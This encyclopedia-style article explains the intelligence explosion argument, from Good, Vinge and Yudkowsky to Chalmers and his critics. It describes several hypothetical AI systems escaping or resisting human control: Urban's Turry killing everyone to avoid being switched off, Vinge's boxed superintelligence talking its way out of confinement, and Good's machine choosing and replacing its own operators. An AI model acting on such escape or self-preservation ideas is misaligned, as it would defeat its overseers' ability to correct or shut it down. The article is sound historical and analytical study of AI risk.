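# Public warnings about advanced AI in the 2010s and the intelligence explosion argument

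## The warnings and the argument in outline

Between 2013 and 2019, books, essays, open letters and press articles warned the public that artificial intelligence (AI) might surpass human intelligence and escape human control. Most relied on the same argument, which the British statistician I. J. Good had made in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would design an even better one, which would do the same in turn, leading to an "intelligence explosion".

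One newspaper column set out the whole argument in May 2014, while the science-fiction film *Transcendence* was in cinemas. In *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, published in The Independent, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that self-driving cars and digital assistants would probably look minor beside what the coming decades would bring. They argued that no law of physics stops matter from computing better than a human brain does, and that machines with superhuman intelligence could then go on improving their own design. In the short term it would matter who controlled AI, but the long-term question was "whether it can be controlled at all".

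Eight months later Tim Urban told the story at far greater length on Wait But Why (2015), a blog for general readers. Urban cited a survey in which the median AI expert gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040. In the essay's first part, which Gizmodo Australia republished, a machine that understands the world as well as a four-year-old solves the deepest open problem in physics within an hour, and ninety minutes later it is far beyond any human mind. The second part is about Turry, a machine whose makers gave it one goal, to keep getting better at writing a short note to customers. Turry ends up killing everyone on Earth, without malice, because people might switch it off and their atoms are useful for making more notes.

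The main works for general readers were James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), Urban's essay, Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), along with an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in January 2015.

### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work people can do. A program that only plays chess doesn't qualify, however well it plays, but a system that could draft a contract, debug software and pick up an unfamiliar desk job about as fast as a new employee would. Forecasts depend a good deal on the exact definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, counts a system as AGI if it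 can perform most economically valuable work at or above the human level. It also describes a large survey of experts that used two stricter targets. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, says this definition excludes the chess computer Deep Blue, which is good at only one thing. It also excludes the scientific community, which does things no single scientist could but is too loosely joined to count as one intellect (nobody can have a real-time conversation with it). Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, set a higher bar, requiring a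 system to be more capable than large organisations of people. A machine that far outclassed every individual expert, but not a big company full of them, would meet only Bostrom's definition.

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems and to test new ideas. It is not the same as intelligence. Urban gives the example of China's Tianhe-2, the world's fastest supercomputer in 2015, which performed about 34 quadrillion calculations a second, over three times the inventor Ray Kurzweil's estimate for a human brain. It still lacked general intelligence, because nobody knew what program would produce it.

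Recursive self-improvement is a feedback loop in which AI helps build more capable AI, whether or not progress accelerates. The loop can be much more ordinary than the popular picture of a single program rewriting its own code. Genewein and colleagues mention AI systems that write or select better training data for the next generation of models, and think it plausible that this already happens.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability that comes from AI systems designing better AI systems. Urban imagines a machine at the level of a village idiot, programmed to raise its own intelligence. Once it reaches Einstein's level, it finds the work easier and so makes a larger jump the next time. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, give a measurable definition in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*: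 AI-driven progress that packs years of advances into months or less. For example, four years' worth of progress in one summer would count if AI systems caused it.

"Technological singularity" is an older and looser name, and people have used it for at least three things. In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge recalled that John von Neumann had applied the word to accelerating technology in general, and to a point past which human affairs could not go on as before. Vinge considered the creation of superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Mathematicians mean something narrower, a quantity that becomes infinite at a finite time. AI capability that doubled once a year would never reach such a point, but it would get there within two years if the first doubling took a year, the next six months, the next three months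 and so on. Genewein and colleagues note that writers now use "singularity" for any very rapid rise, even one that never becomes infinite.

A timeline is a forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive, such as "AGI by 2040." Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and takeoff speed refers to how long that takes. If AGI arrived in March and superintelligence in June, the takeoff would have lasted three months.

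Takeoff speed refers to how fast AI systems' intelligence changes, and the world around them may change at a different rate. Gopal Sarma, later the first author of the RAND study, made this point in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017). A superintelligence that emerged in a week might still need years to run experiments and build factories. A fast takeoff also doesn't have to be an intelligence explosion. Joseph Carlsmith defines the two separately in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), because capability could rise rapidly for reasons other than AI-driven feedback. A sudden hundredfold increase in spending on compute might cause such a rise.

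### Four premises

With these terms the argument behind the warnings comes down to four claims:

1. Arrival: people will build human-level AI.
2. Self-improvement: human-level AI can design better AI.
3. Acceleration: the gains compound quickly, so that superintelligence follows soon after.
4. Danger: the result is not safe by default. Unless its designers succeed in giving it suitable aims, it will act against human interests.

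Together, the first three claims imply an intelligence explosion, and the fourth turns that prediction into a warning. Each claim can be true even if the next is false.

AGI could arrive and not go on to improve itself. One route to AGI that Urban describes is to scan a human brain in fine detail and run the copy on a computer. The copy would be as able as the original person, but that person might be a violinist rather than an AI researcher, and the engineers who made the copy might not know why it works or how to improve it. Human-level AI could also matter no more than the internet or the smartphone did, and arrive slowly enough for societies to adjust. Genewein and colleagues mention this "normal technology" view as an alternative that could still prove right.

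Urban tended to combine the first two premises, and wrote that most current models for reaching AGI had the AI getting there by self-improvement. Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the safety of advanced AI, disagreed in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence* (2015). He expected human engineers to do most of the work until shortly before AGI, when self-improvement would take over. He added that almost nobody in AI was then working directly on recursive self-improvement, because it was too far beyond what existing systems could do.

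Observers also disagree about what counts as self-improvement. AI researchers now use AI in their own work. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, notes that some observers see this as the early stages of Good's loop, while others see it as a improvement in tools, like the move from paper to spreadsheets.

AI systems could keep designing better successors without progress accelerating. Suppose a system designs a successor that scores 10 points higher on some scale of ability. That successor designs one that scores 5 points higher still, the next gain is 2.5 points, and so on. Each system builds a better one, but the total gain never exceeds 20 points. Progress could also continue at a steady pace if each increase in the systems' ability were just enough to offset the greater difficulty of the next problem.

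Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could hold the loop back. Discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Experiments need compute, and training needs data. Some research tasks may be hard to automate. Some steps take time no matter who performs them, and a single training run can last three months or more. Muehlhauser had made a similar objection to Urban's ninety-minute leap, arguing that much knowledge comes from interacting with the world and that even a one-second experiment is slow by a computer's standards. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of the reasoning behind opposing opinions on AI risk, includes the optimists' argument that self-improving AI would meet increasing friction, so an explosion is unlikely and society would have time to notice AGI and respond.

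Some well-known thinkers have defended the idea of acceleration without danger. Kurzweil expected AGI by 2029 and a singularity by 2045, and looked forward to both. In a passage Urban quotes, he predicted that superintelligence would be embedded in people's bodies and brains, and "will reflect our values because it will be us". Sarma's note contains the more conditional argument that a fast takeoff would disrupt the world less than a slow one if designers get the first systems right. In 2003, Bostrom thought a superintelligence's highest goal could be to serve humanity, but could equally well be to make as many paperclips as possible. On that view, intelligence alone doesn't determine whether a system is safe, and the fourth premise depends on which goals designers manage to build in.

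The premises do not form a strict chain, however, because AI could be dangerous even if progress did not accelerate. Carlsmith reports that some people assume misaligned AI (AI whose aims conflict with those of its makers) threatens humanity only if takeoff is fast, leaves one group far ahead, or comes from an intelligence explosion. He thinks this may be because the earlier literature emphasized such scenarios. But a country might hand its tax office to AI systems, then its power grid, then its army, over forty years. If the systems' aims were slightly wrong all along, and only the systems still knew how everything worked, the country could lose control without a sudden crisis. Chan and colleagues likewise treat the loss of human oversight as a risk in addition to speed, because people who no longer do the research may lose the expertise they would need to find its faults.

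A reader who gives arrival an 80 percent chance, and each later premise an 80 percent chance if the earlier ones hold, should give all four premises together about a 41 percent chance (0.8 to the fourth power). That is the probability of an intelligence explosion that turns out unsafe. The probability of losing control of AI by any route is at least as high, because it also includes slower routes. So even a decisive objection to acceleration does not refute the fourth premise.

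### When, and how fast

The arrival premise raises the question of when advanced AI would arrive, and the acceleration premise raises the question of how long its acceleration would take. These questions are easy to confuse because they were often answered together in the popular works.

Suppose one forecaster predicts AGI in 2060 and a takeoff of a few days, while another predicts AGI in 2030 and a takeoff of twenty years. The first sounds calmer and in 2029 would probably tell people not to worry, but is the one who expects an intelligence explosion. The second expects superintelligence by 2050, a decade earlier than the first, but without an explosion.

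The two forecasts call for different preparations. If AGI comes in 2060 and takeoff lasts days, people have decades to work on safety but no human-level system to practise on, and hardly any time to correct a mistake once one exists. If AGI comes in 2030 and takeoff lasts twenty years, people have little time to prepare before it arrives but a long period afterwards to study real systems, correct mistakes and write laws.

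Evidence also bears differently on timelines and takeoff speeds. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2031, the 2030 forecast was wrong, but that doesn't show how long a takeoff would last. If AGI arrives in 2030 and improves only modestly over the next year, the forecaster who predicted a fast takeoff in 2060 was wrong about both the date and the speed.

Real forecasts can also be split into timeline and takeoff. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom did not commit to a timeline, saying that superintelligence might come within a few decades or take much longer. He was bolder about takeoff, allowing that the last stage might be "a matter of days rather than years". The survey that Urban cited had separate questions on each. Its median answers were even odds of AGI by 2040, then a 10 percent chance of superintelligence within two years of AGI and a 75 percent chance within thirty. Urban guessed from the last two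 figures that the experts would have given even odds that takeoff would last twenty years or less, and he added twenty years to 2040 to get superintelligence in 2060. An error in either the timeline or the takeoff estimate would make that date wrong.

When AGI will arrive and how fast takeoff will be are separate questions, but the answer to one may influence the answer to the other. In 2023 OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* laid them out as a two-by-two grid, with AGI soon or far off and takeoff slow or fast. Many at the company thought the safest combination was AGI soon with a slow takeoff, partly because a later arrival might leave more computing power available for the first AGI to use immediately, which could make takeoff faster.

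## The idea before 2010

### Good's report and Good's paper

Good first described the explosion near the end of a lecture on the perceptron, a network of artificial neurons that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt hoped would learn to tell shapes apart. He gave the lecture at an IBM research laboratory in New York State in December 1958, while working for Britain's Royal Naval Scientific Service, and IBM printed it the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). After sixteen pages on neurons, brain anatomy and perceptron designs, Good considered what would follow if such work succeeded. He wrote that a good enough machine, costing perhaps $100 million, could start designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. People would hand all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer need to work. Good thought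 that whether this led to a Utopia or to "the extermination of the human race" would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

All four premises are there. A page earlier, Good had judged it more likely than not that somebody would develop a useful artificial brain within a century. He expected a fast takeoff because a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it neared a critical size. The world would therefore go in "a very short transition period" from having no good machines to having large numbers of excellent ones. He valued the rival line of research, which simulated intelligence on ordinary computers, because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

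Parts of the idea were already in circulation. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a 2012 online timeline of early writings, includes lectures from 1949 in which the mathematician John von Neumann discussed automata that build other automata. He argued that below a critical size, an automaton can build only things simpler than itself, but above it each could build something more complex, and the process could become "explosive". In 1951 Alan Turing wrote that once machine thinking had started, it would not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers". Good knew Turing well. They had talked about intelligent machines while breaking German codes at Bletchley Park, according to *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from Barrat's *Our Final Invention*. But von Neumann was writing about complexity and Turing about computers that learn, while Good described machines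 taking over the design of machines.

Good gave the argument its name and its usual form in a 1965 paper. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. His conclusion rests largely on the definition, because a machine that beats everyone at everything also beats everyone at machine design. The definition doesn't explain how anyone would get from a machine of ordinary human ability to an ultraintelligent one, but Good thought the gap was small. B. V. Bowden had remarked on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied, without giving a reason for the figure, that if people could build such a machine, they could probably build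 an ultraintelligent one at double the cost.

The paper opens by claiming that human survival "depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine". Good gave little argument for this. He wrote that the machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely and might solve the problems that "microbes and men" had created, but that it might also make the human race redundant. Someone had estimated the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the world at 100 billion pounds or more, and Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million Keyneses, "although the sign is uncertain".

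Good's best-known paragraph ends by calling the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good evidently did not expect people to know how to control the machine. They would have to ask it, and they could trust its answer only if it was already docile. Later writers often omit the condition. For example, the quotation in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* stops just before it. Good also omitted the condition when he repeated the claim in his conclusions.

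He returned to the problem in 1970, in a passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* reproduces. He wrote that switching off the power might not work, because the machine could recommend its own operators, pick older men who had no fear for their jobs, and later replace them with robots. He concluded that people had to watch the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians.

The intelligence explosion takes up about one page of Good's paper, which runs to more than fifty. Most of the rest is a theory of how brains store meaning, which later readers did not take up. It starts from the psychologist Donald Hebb's proposal that a thought corresponds to an assembly, a large group of neurons that fire together. Good added subassemblies, smaller groups that stay active for some seconds after the whole assembly stops firing and so influence which assembly fires next. In this theory, a sentence's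 meaning for a listener consists of the subassemblies it leaves active, and two sentences mean nearly the same thing if they leave nearly the same subassemblies active.

I. J. Good thought brains stored meanings rather than wordings to save space. If every fact could be worded a hundred ways, a brain that stored meanings would need only one link to connect two facts, instead of 10,000 links for every possible pair of wordings. An ultraintelligent machine would need to save space in the same way. Good thought its designers could build it without first solving the philosophy of meaning, because a vast artificial neural network could learn meaning through reward and punishment, much as a child does.

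Readers could ignore Good's ideas about how to build the machine because the explosion argument applies to any machine that is clever enough, however it works. Those ideas still proved to be an accurate forecast in most respects. The leading AI systems of 2026 are very large neural networks that learned language from examples and from reinforcement, although they don't use the miniature radio links that Good suggested for connecting artificial neurons.

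Good later changed his mind about survival. He wrote a short biography of himself when the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award in 1998, but nobody read it out at the ceremony. Barrat got a copy from Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant for many years. In it, Good quoted the opening sentence of the 1965 paper and said he now suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition made it impossible for people to prevent the machines from taking over, and wrote of himself in the third person, "He thinks we are lemmings."

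Good changed his mind about the intelligence explosion less than Pendleton remembered. He still expected machines to take over, but he no longer believed that this would save anyone. Barrat, who had grouped him with the optimists, calls it a U-turn. It looks less like one given that the 1959 report already included extermination as one of two possible outcomes. The note is also very short, and the only reason it gives is competition between countries.

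### Von Neumann's remark and Vinge's essay

The term "singularity" came from an obituary of John von Neumann, and Good never used it for the explosion. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958), the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, a friend of twenty-five years, described one of von Neumann's conversations, about the "ever accelerating progress of technology". Ulam wrote that this progress seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

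Writers have relied heavily on that sentence, but it paraphrases a conversation and doesn't make clear which of the two men used the word. In a letter accompanying a draft of the obituary, Ulam apologised that it was "written in haste". The sentence also doesn't mention thinking machines. Von Neumann's worries at the time were broader. In *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), he discussed nuclear energy, automation and control of the climate, and argued that technology was outgrowing a planet of fixed size. He lectured separately on machines that build more complex machines.

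Vernor Vinge applied the word "singularity" to machine intelligence in an opinion piece for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. The piece is the earliest example of this sense in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry for the word. Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, kept in Elon University's collection of predictions, he gave the same reason for the name, saying that things beyond that point are "completely unknowable". *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes a similar thought from Julius Lukasiewicz, who wrote in 1974 that a merely intelligent man was unlikely to predict what an ultraintelligent device would do.

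Vinge's fullest statement was the 1993 essay, which he presented at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. Good had described one way to reach superhuman intelligence, and Vinge listed four. Developers might build a superhumanly intelligent computer. A large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up" as a single intelligence. People might become so closely connected to their computers that the pair counted as superhuman. Biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge thought that strengthening human intelligence was probably much easier than building AI from nothing, because the hardest development problems were already solved in people. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks in any written intelligence test.

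Vinge supported the acceleration premise by comparing animals with people. Animals adapt to new problems, but often no faster than natural selection allows. People can imagine the results of an action before trying it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that minds able to run such simulations at much higher speeds would produce a jump of the same size, and would use some of their speed to create still more intelligent minds. The analogy makes a large change plausible, but it provides no way to estimate how long the change would take.

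Vinge disagreed with Good most sharply about control. He wrote that Good had described the runaway growth of machine intelligence but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences, since an ultraintelligent machine would be no more humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested confining such machines and examining their results before using them. Vinge thought confinement would fail, and asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Over years of their own time, the prisoners could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to their release. He thought strict rules in the machine's mind would also fail, because they would make it less capable and competitors would build the unrestricted version. He expected the same competition to prevent any government from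 stopping the work by law.

This claim is in some tension with Vinge's own warnings. He thought human extinction was possible, and he compared people to someone who starts an avalanche but can still choose where to push, which implies that some preparations are better than others. If nothing about life after the singularity were knowable, he would have no grounds for fearing it and no way to tell a good preparation from a bad one. His argument needs only the weaker claim that forecasts past that point are unreliable.

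He also described what people would see if he was wrong. Machines might be unable to think at all, as the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle argued, or a single neuron might compute far more than most researchers believed. In either case, he expected hardware progress to begin leveling off in the early 2000s, because nobody would be able to automate the design work that further progress needed. Some computers would be very powerful, but none would ever become aware.

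### Hardware curves and seed AI

Vinge based his confidence that superhuman intelligence was near largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, drawing on the work of Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec estimated how much computing a human brain does, plotted the computing power of machines year by year, and projected when they would match the brain. Kurzweil applied the same reasoning to technology as a whole. He argued that when one kind of device reached its limits, another would replace it, as transistors had replaced vacuum tubes, so the exponential trend would continue.

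Even large errors about the brain's computing power change the forecast date fairly little. Vinge reported on a workshop at the company Thinking Machines in August 1992, where a minority put the largest computers within a factor of a thousand of the human brain, while another minority suspected they might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, closing the smaller gap takes about fifteen years and the larger about fifty, so a ten-million-fold disagreement about the brain would move the date by only thirty-five years. Most participants accepted Moravec's estimate of ten to forty years.

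Exponential trends are much less useful for predicting software than hardware. Vinge expected the programming to involve many false starts, so that machines would become self-aware only after their hardware was well beyond the brain's. The trends also don't include a feedback loop from AI. Human engineers had sustained them for decades, and if they continued to do so, machines would surpass the brain without an intelligence explosion.

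Moravec thought this future was dangerous but wanted to hurry towards it anyway. *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes him writing in 1988 that intelligent machines "threaten our existence", but that sooner or later a deadly virus, an asteroid or the swelling sun would do the same. He argued that a bigger and more competent culture has a better chance of surviving such events. This supplies the argument missing from Good's opening sentence, but it supports building the machines eventually far better than building them early. Asteroids large enough to end a civilisation are very rare, so spending a few decades on safety would add little to that risk.

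Around 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young American writer on AI, made the feedback loop central again with what he called seed AI, a program that would understand its own source code well enough to rewrite it. The improved version would be better at rewriting code, and would rewrite itself again. Good's machine had to surpass everyone at everything before the explosion began, but a seed AI could start out far below human ability in most respects, as long as it was good at improving itself. Good had once come close to this idea when he mentioned a science-fiction story about a machine that refused to design a better one for fear of losing its job. He remarked that the machine could instead "gradually improve itself out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment. Yudkowsky's version needed no new equipment, at least to begin with, so there was no obvious reason its progress would have to wait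 for factories.

In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small charity that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It first aimed to speed up the creation of superhuman AI. Within a few years Yudkowsky came to think that such a system would be dangerous unless its makers first worked out how to give it safe goals, and the institute began working on that problem. The popular image of a lone program rewriting itself overnight comes more from Yudkowsky's idea of seed AI than from Good's writing.

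### Three ideas with one name

By the mid-2000s, "the singularity" could mean Kurzweil's exponential curves of technological progress, Vinge's claim that the future becomes unpredictable once machines are smarter than humans, or Good's feedback loop in which intelligent machines design still more intelligent ones. Yudkowsky (2007) complained that people mixed these ideas together into "Singularity paste", and distinguished them by what the strongest version of each would imply.

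| Idea | Main advocates | Strong claim | Forecasts beyond superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Kurzweil | Technology follows smooth curves, usually exponential | Possible, by extending the curves |
| Event horizon | Vinge | Nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do | Impossible |
| Intelligence explosion | Good, Yudkowsky | Each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average, more than one further improvement | The old curves break, and superintelligence follows quickly |

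The strong claims contradict one another. For example, someone might extend the historical trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. In Vinge's view, this person is guessing at what minds beyond human understanding will do. In Yudkowsky's view, the forecast is much too slow, because the trend reflects how fast human engineers worked, and by 2099 the engineers would be machines running at the speed of transistors.

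Milder versions fit together well enough, and Vinge held all three. He used the hardware trend to say when the event would come, the feedback loop to say why it would be fast, and the black hole to say what could be known about the far side. What people can't do is use Kurzweil's smooth curves as evidence for a sudden explosion. A curve that has kept its shape for a century is, if anything, evidence that progress in tools has not so far caused a runaway. (Yudkowsky also credited Vinge with coining the word, which Ulam had put into print twenty-five years before the *Omni* piece.)

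### The claim for Condorcet

Different people were first to propose each idea. In a 2019 *AI Magazine* article, *Nicolas de Condorcet and the First Intelligence Explosion Hypothesis*, Prasad credited the intelligence explosion hypothesis to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who died in 1794.

The case starts from Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Suppose a group votes on whether a statement is true, and each member judges independently and has the same better-than-even chance of being right. The larger the group, the more likely the majority is to be right, and the probability approaches certainty. If each voter is right 60 percent of the time, a majority of eleven is right about 75 percent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 percent. Prasad connects this theorem to a feedback loop in Condorcet's writings on history. Better collective judgment improves education, which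 makes each voter more reliable, and medicine, which increases the number of voters. Both changes improve collective judgment further. Condorcet believed that progress was accelerating for such reasons, and noted that an ordinary person leaving school in the 1790s could know more mathematics than Isaac Newton had. He also expected human lifespans to keep lengthening and hoped that education might in time improve the human body and mind.

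Prasad deliberately defines an intelligence explosion broadly, as roughly any acceleration of knowledge and technology that radically changes humanity. Condorcet's account meets this definition, and he has a fair claim to be an early author of the idea of accelerating change. His account also includes a feedback loop, but the intelligence in it is that of human voters and students, none of whom designs a more intelligent successor.

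The mathematics doesn't describe an explosion either. The jury theorem doesn't involve time or growth, and each added voter helps less than the last. Going from one voter to eleven adds 15 percentage points in the example above, while going from 101 to 111 adds about half a point. A probability can't rise above 1, so the gains must level off. The acceleration comes entirely from the loop that Condorcet described in words. The novelist Samuel Butler has a better claim to have anticipated machines that overtake people. In 1863 he wrote that people were creating their own successors by giving machines more power every day, and he recommended destroying every machine. Butler's machines still relied on people to improve them. Of the writings in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Good's 1959 report is the first in which machines clearly do the improving themselves, in a runaway process that might kill everyone.

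### Outside the field

In 1965 Good found it "curious" that people so seldom made the point outside science fiction, and for decades it continued to appear mostly there. Stanley Kubrick consulted him about computers for *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), a military computer improves itself and takes over the world, and in Thomas Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a program spreads across computer networks, gets better at thinking and fakes its own death. In 1970 Good called for an association to study the implications, and hoped that people would discuss the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. The closest thing to such an association in the 1990s was the Extropians, a mailing list of technological optimists. Subscribers agreed to keep the early discussions private, though Bostrom and Yudkowsky later developed some of the list's ideas in public.

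AI researchers had practical reasons to avoid the subject. The argument begins with a machine that can match or outdo a human engineer. No program in 1975 or 1995 could do that, so even a researcher who accepted Good's whole argument had no experiment to run. Funding also fell sharply in the mid-1970s and again in the late 1980s, after systems failed to do what their makers had predicted. Anyone who then predicted superhuman machines risked sounding like the people whose promises had led to the cuts. Vinge acknowledged the problem in 1993, citing the writer Charles Platt's observation that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years.

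The idea's advocates were also easy to dismiss. Few of them held posts in AI departments, and some promised immortality. Yudkowsky listed a fourth meaning of "singularity", which he heard from people who knew of the idea only second-hand. They took it to mean that some "crazy nerds" expected an unspecified huge event, much as a religion might. A science journalist who interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008 recalled in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that the conversation had gone badly, and compared Yudkowsky's beliefs about machines to the belief that Jesus rose from the dead.

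The intelligence explosion argument seems to have drawn little detailed criticism. When a reader objected that *AI Risk & Opportunity* left out the sceptics, its compiler asked for any critique of the argument from before 1993, and nobody in the discussion produced one. Penrose and Searle had attacked an earlier step, the possibility of thinking machines, but many people in the field did not share their objection. Participants at the 1992 workshop generally agreed that minds could exist in something other than a biological brain, and argued about how much hardware one would need.

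## Would a smarter machine build a smarter one still?

The philosopher David Chalmers set the argument out premise by premise in *The Singularity* (2010), published in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. Critics had little to dispute before then. Afterwards they could see which premise they had to deny and what else they would have to accept if they denied it.

### From AI to AI+ to AI++

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++, his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. (Massimo Pigliucci, another philosopher, heard him give the argument as a talk and complained on the website of IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, that he refused to define any of these terms. The paper does define them, though nobody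 has a scale on which to place the mouse.)

The argument has three premises, each with the proviso "absent defeaters":

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He chose long periods to keep his claims cautious, and thought "within years" would also be reasonable for the later steps. The long periods weaken his conclusion, because all three premises could be true even if hardly anyone living through the changes would call them an explosion. This could happen if AI arrived in 2090, AI+ in 2120 and AI++ in 2150.

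Chalmers gives two reasons for expecting AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers who can plan ahead should manage it much faster. Searle's objection that a simulated mind would not understand anything does not affect the argument, because Chalmers measures intelligence purely by behaviour. A machine that did superintelligent work would transform the world whether or not it understood what it was doing.

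The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, since parents who got better at it would not have cleverer children. Simulating a brain isn't extendible either, because a more exact copy is still only as clever as the original. Machine learning is extendible, because once a learning program has reached the human level, its makers can improve the algorithm or train it for longer. Anyone who accepts AI but rejects AI+ has to believe in a remarkable coincidence, either that human intelligence is near an upper limit or that people's ability to create intelligence stops at exactly their own level.

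Chalmers gets from AI+ to AI++ by turning Good's loop into a proof by induction. Suppose people build a machine 10 percent more intelligent than they are. It is better at design than its makers, so it can build a machine more intelligent than any they could have built. If each machine is 10 percent more intelligent than the one before, the 49th will be over a hundred times as intelligent as the people who built the first.

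The induction works only if each gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and thinks it may be the most promising target for opponents. If the gains halved with each generation, the series would soon level off. Percentages also depend on the scale. Machines that score 100, 110 and 121 improve by 10 percent each time, but on a logarithmic scale the same machines rise by equal steps, so each percentage gain is smaller than the last. Chalmers therefore requires a scale that fits ordinary judgements about who is cleverer than whom.

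Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis is thin. He argues that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that one example from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, can't show that the thesis holds over many generations of machines. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer, so the example is weak evidence linking intelligence to design ability. Turing's computers also didn't go on to design anything. These are good objections, and few people had raised them. When Chalmers replied in 2012 to 26 commentaries on his paper, he was mildly disappointed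 that none had concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

The induction also doesn't show how long each step would take. To justify "soon after", Chalmers adds that AI+ would run on hardware much faster than a brain, so each later step should take less time than the step from people to AI+.

A defeater, in Chalmers's argument, is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war could destroy the computer industry, energy could run short, governments could ban the research, or the first AI+ could decide that a more intelligent successor was not in its interests. Chalmers keeps the definition narrow because his conclusion would be nearly empty if anything that prevented superintelligence counted as a defeater. Diminishing returns are not a defeater, because they would refute the argument itself. He thought the most likely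 obstacle was a choice by people or machines not to go on. But cadets and staff at the West Point military academy told him that the United States would not block the research, since a foreign power would then be more likely to get there first.

### Whether "smarter" means anything

Chalmers assumes that intelligence is a quantity a designer can raise. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, rejects this in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), an essay on his website The Technium. He argues that intelligence is a mixture of many abilities with no common measure. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person can do, and nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase, and that AI will produce many kinds of unfamiliar minds, each better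 than people at some things and worse at others.

Even if intelligence consists of many separate skills, a machine could still be smarter than people. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on the blog of Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), compares intelligence with playing centre field in baseball. A centre fielder has to run, throw, judge a pitch, and hit with accuracy and power. These are separate skills, but every professional centre fielder is far better than the post's writer at all of them, and so is plainly the better player. A machine could outdo people in the same way. One reader objected that everyone knows which skills a centre fielder needs, while nobody has an agreed list for intelligence. Without a list, close comparisons are hard to settle, but a large gap can still be clear.

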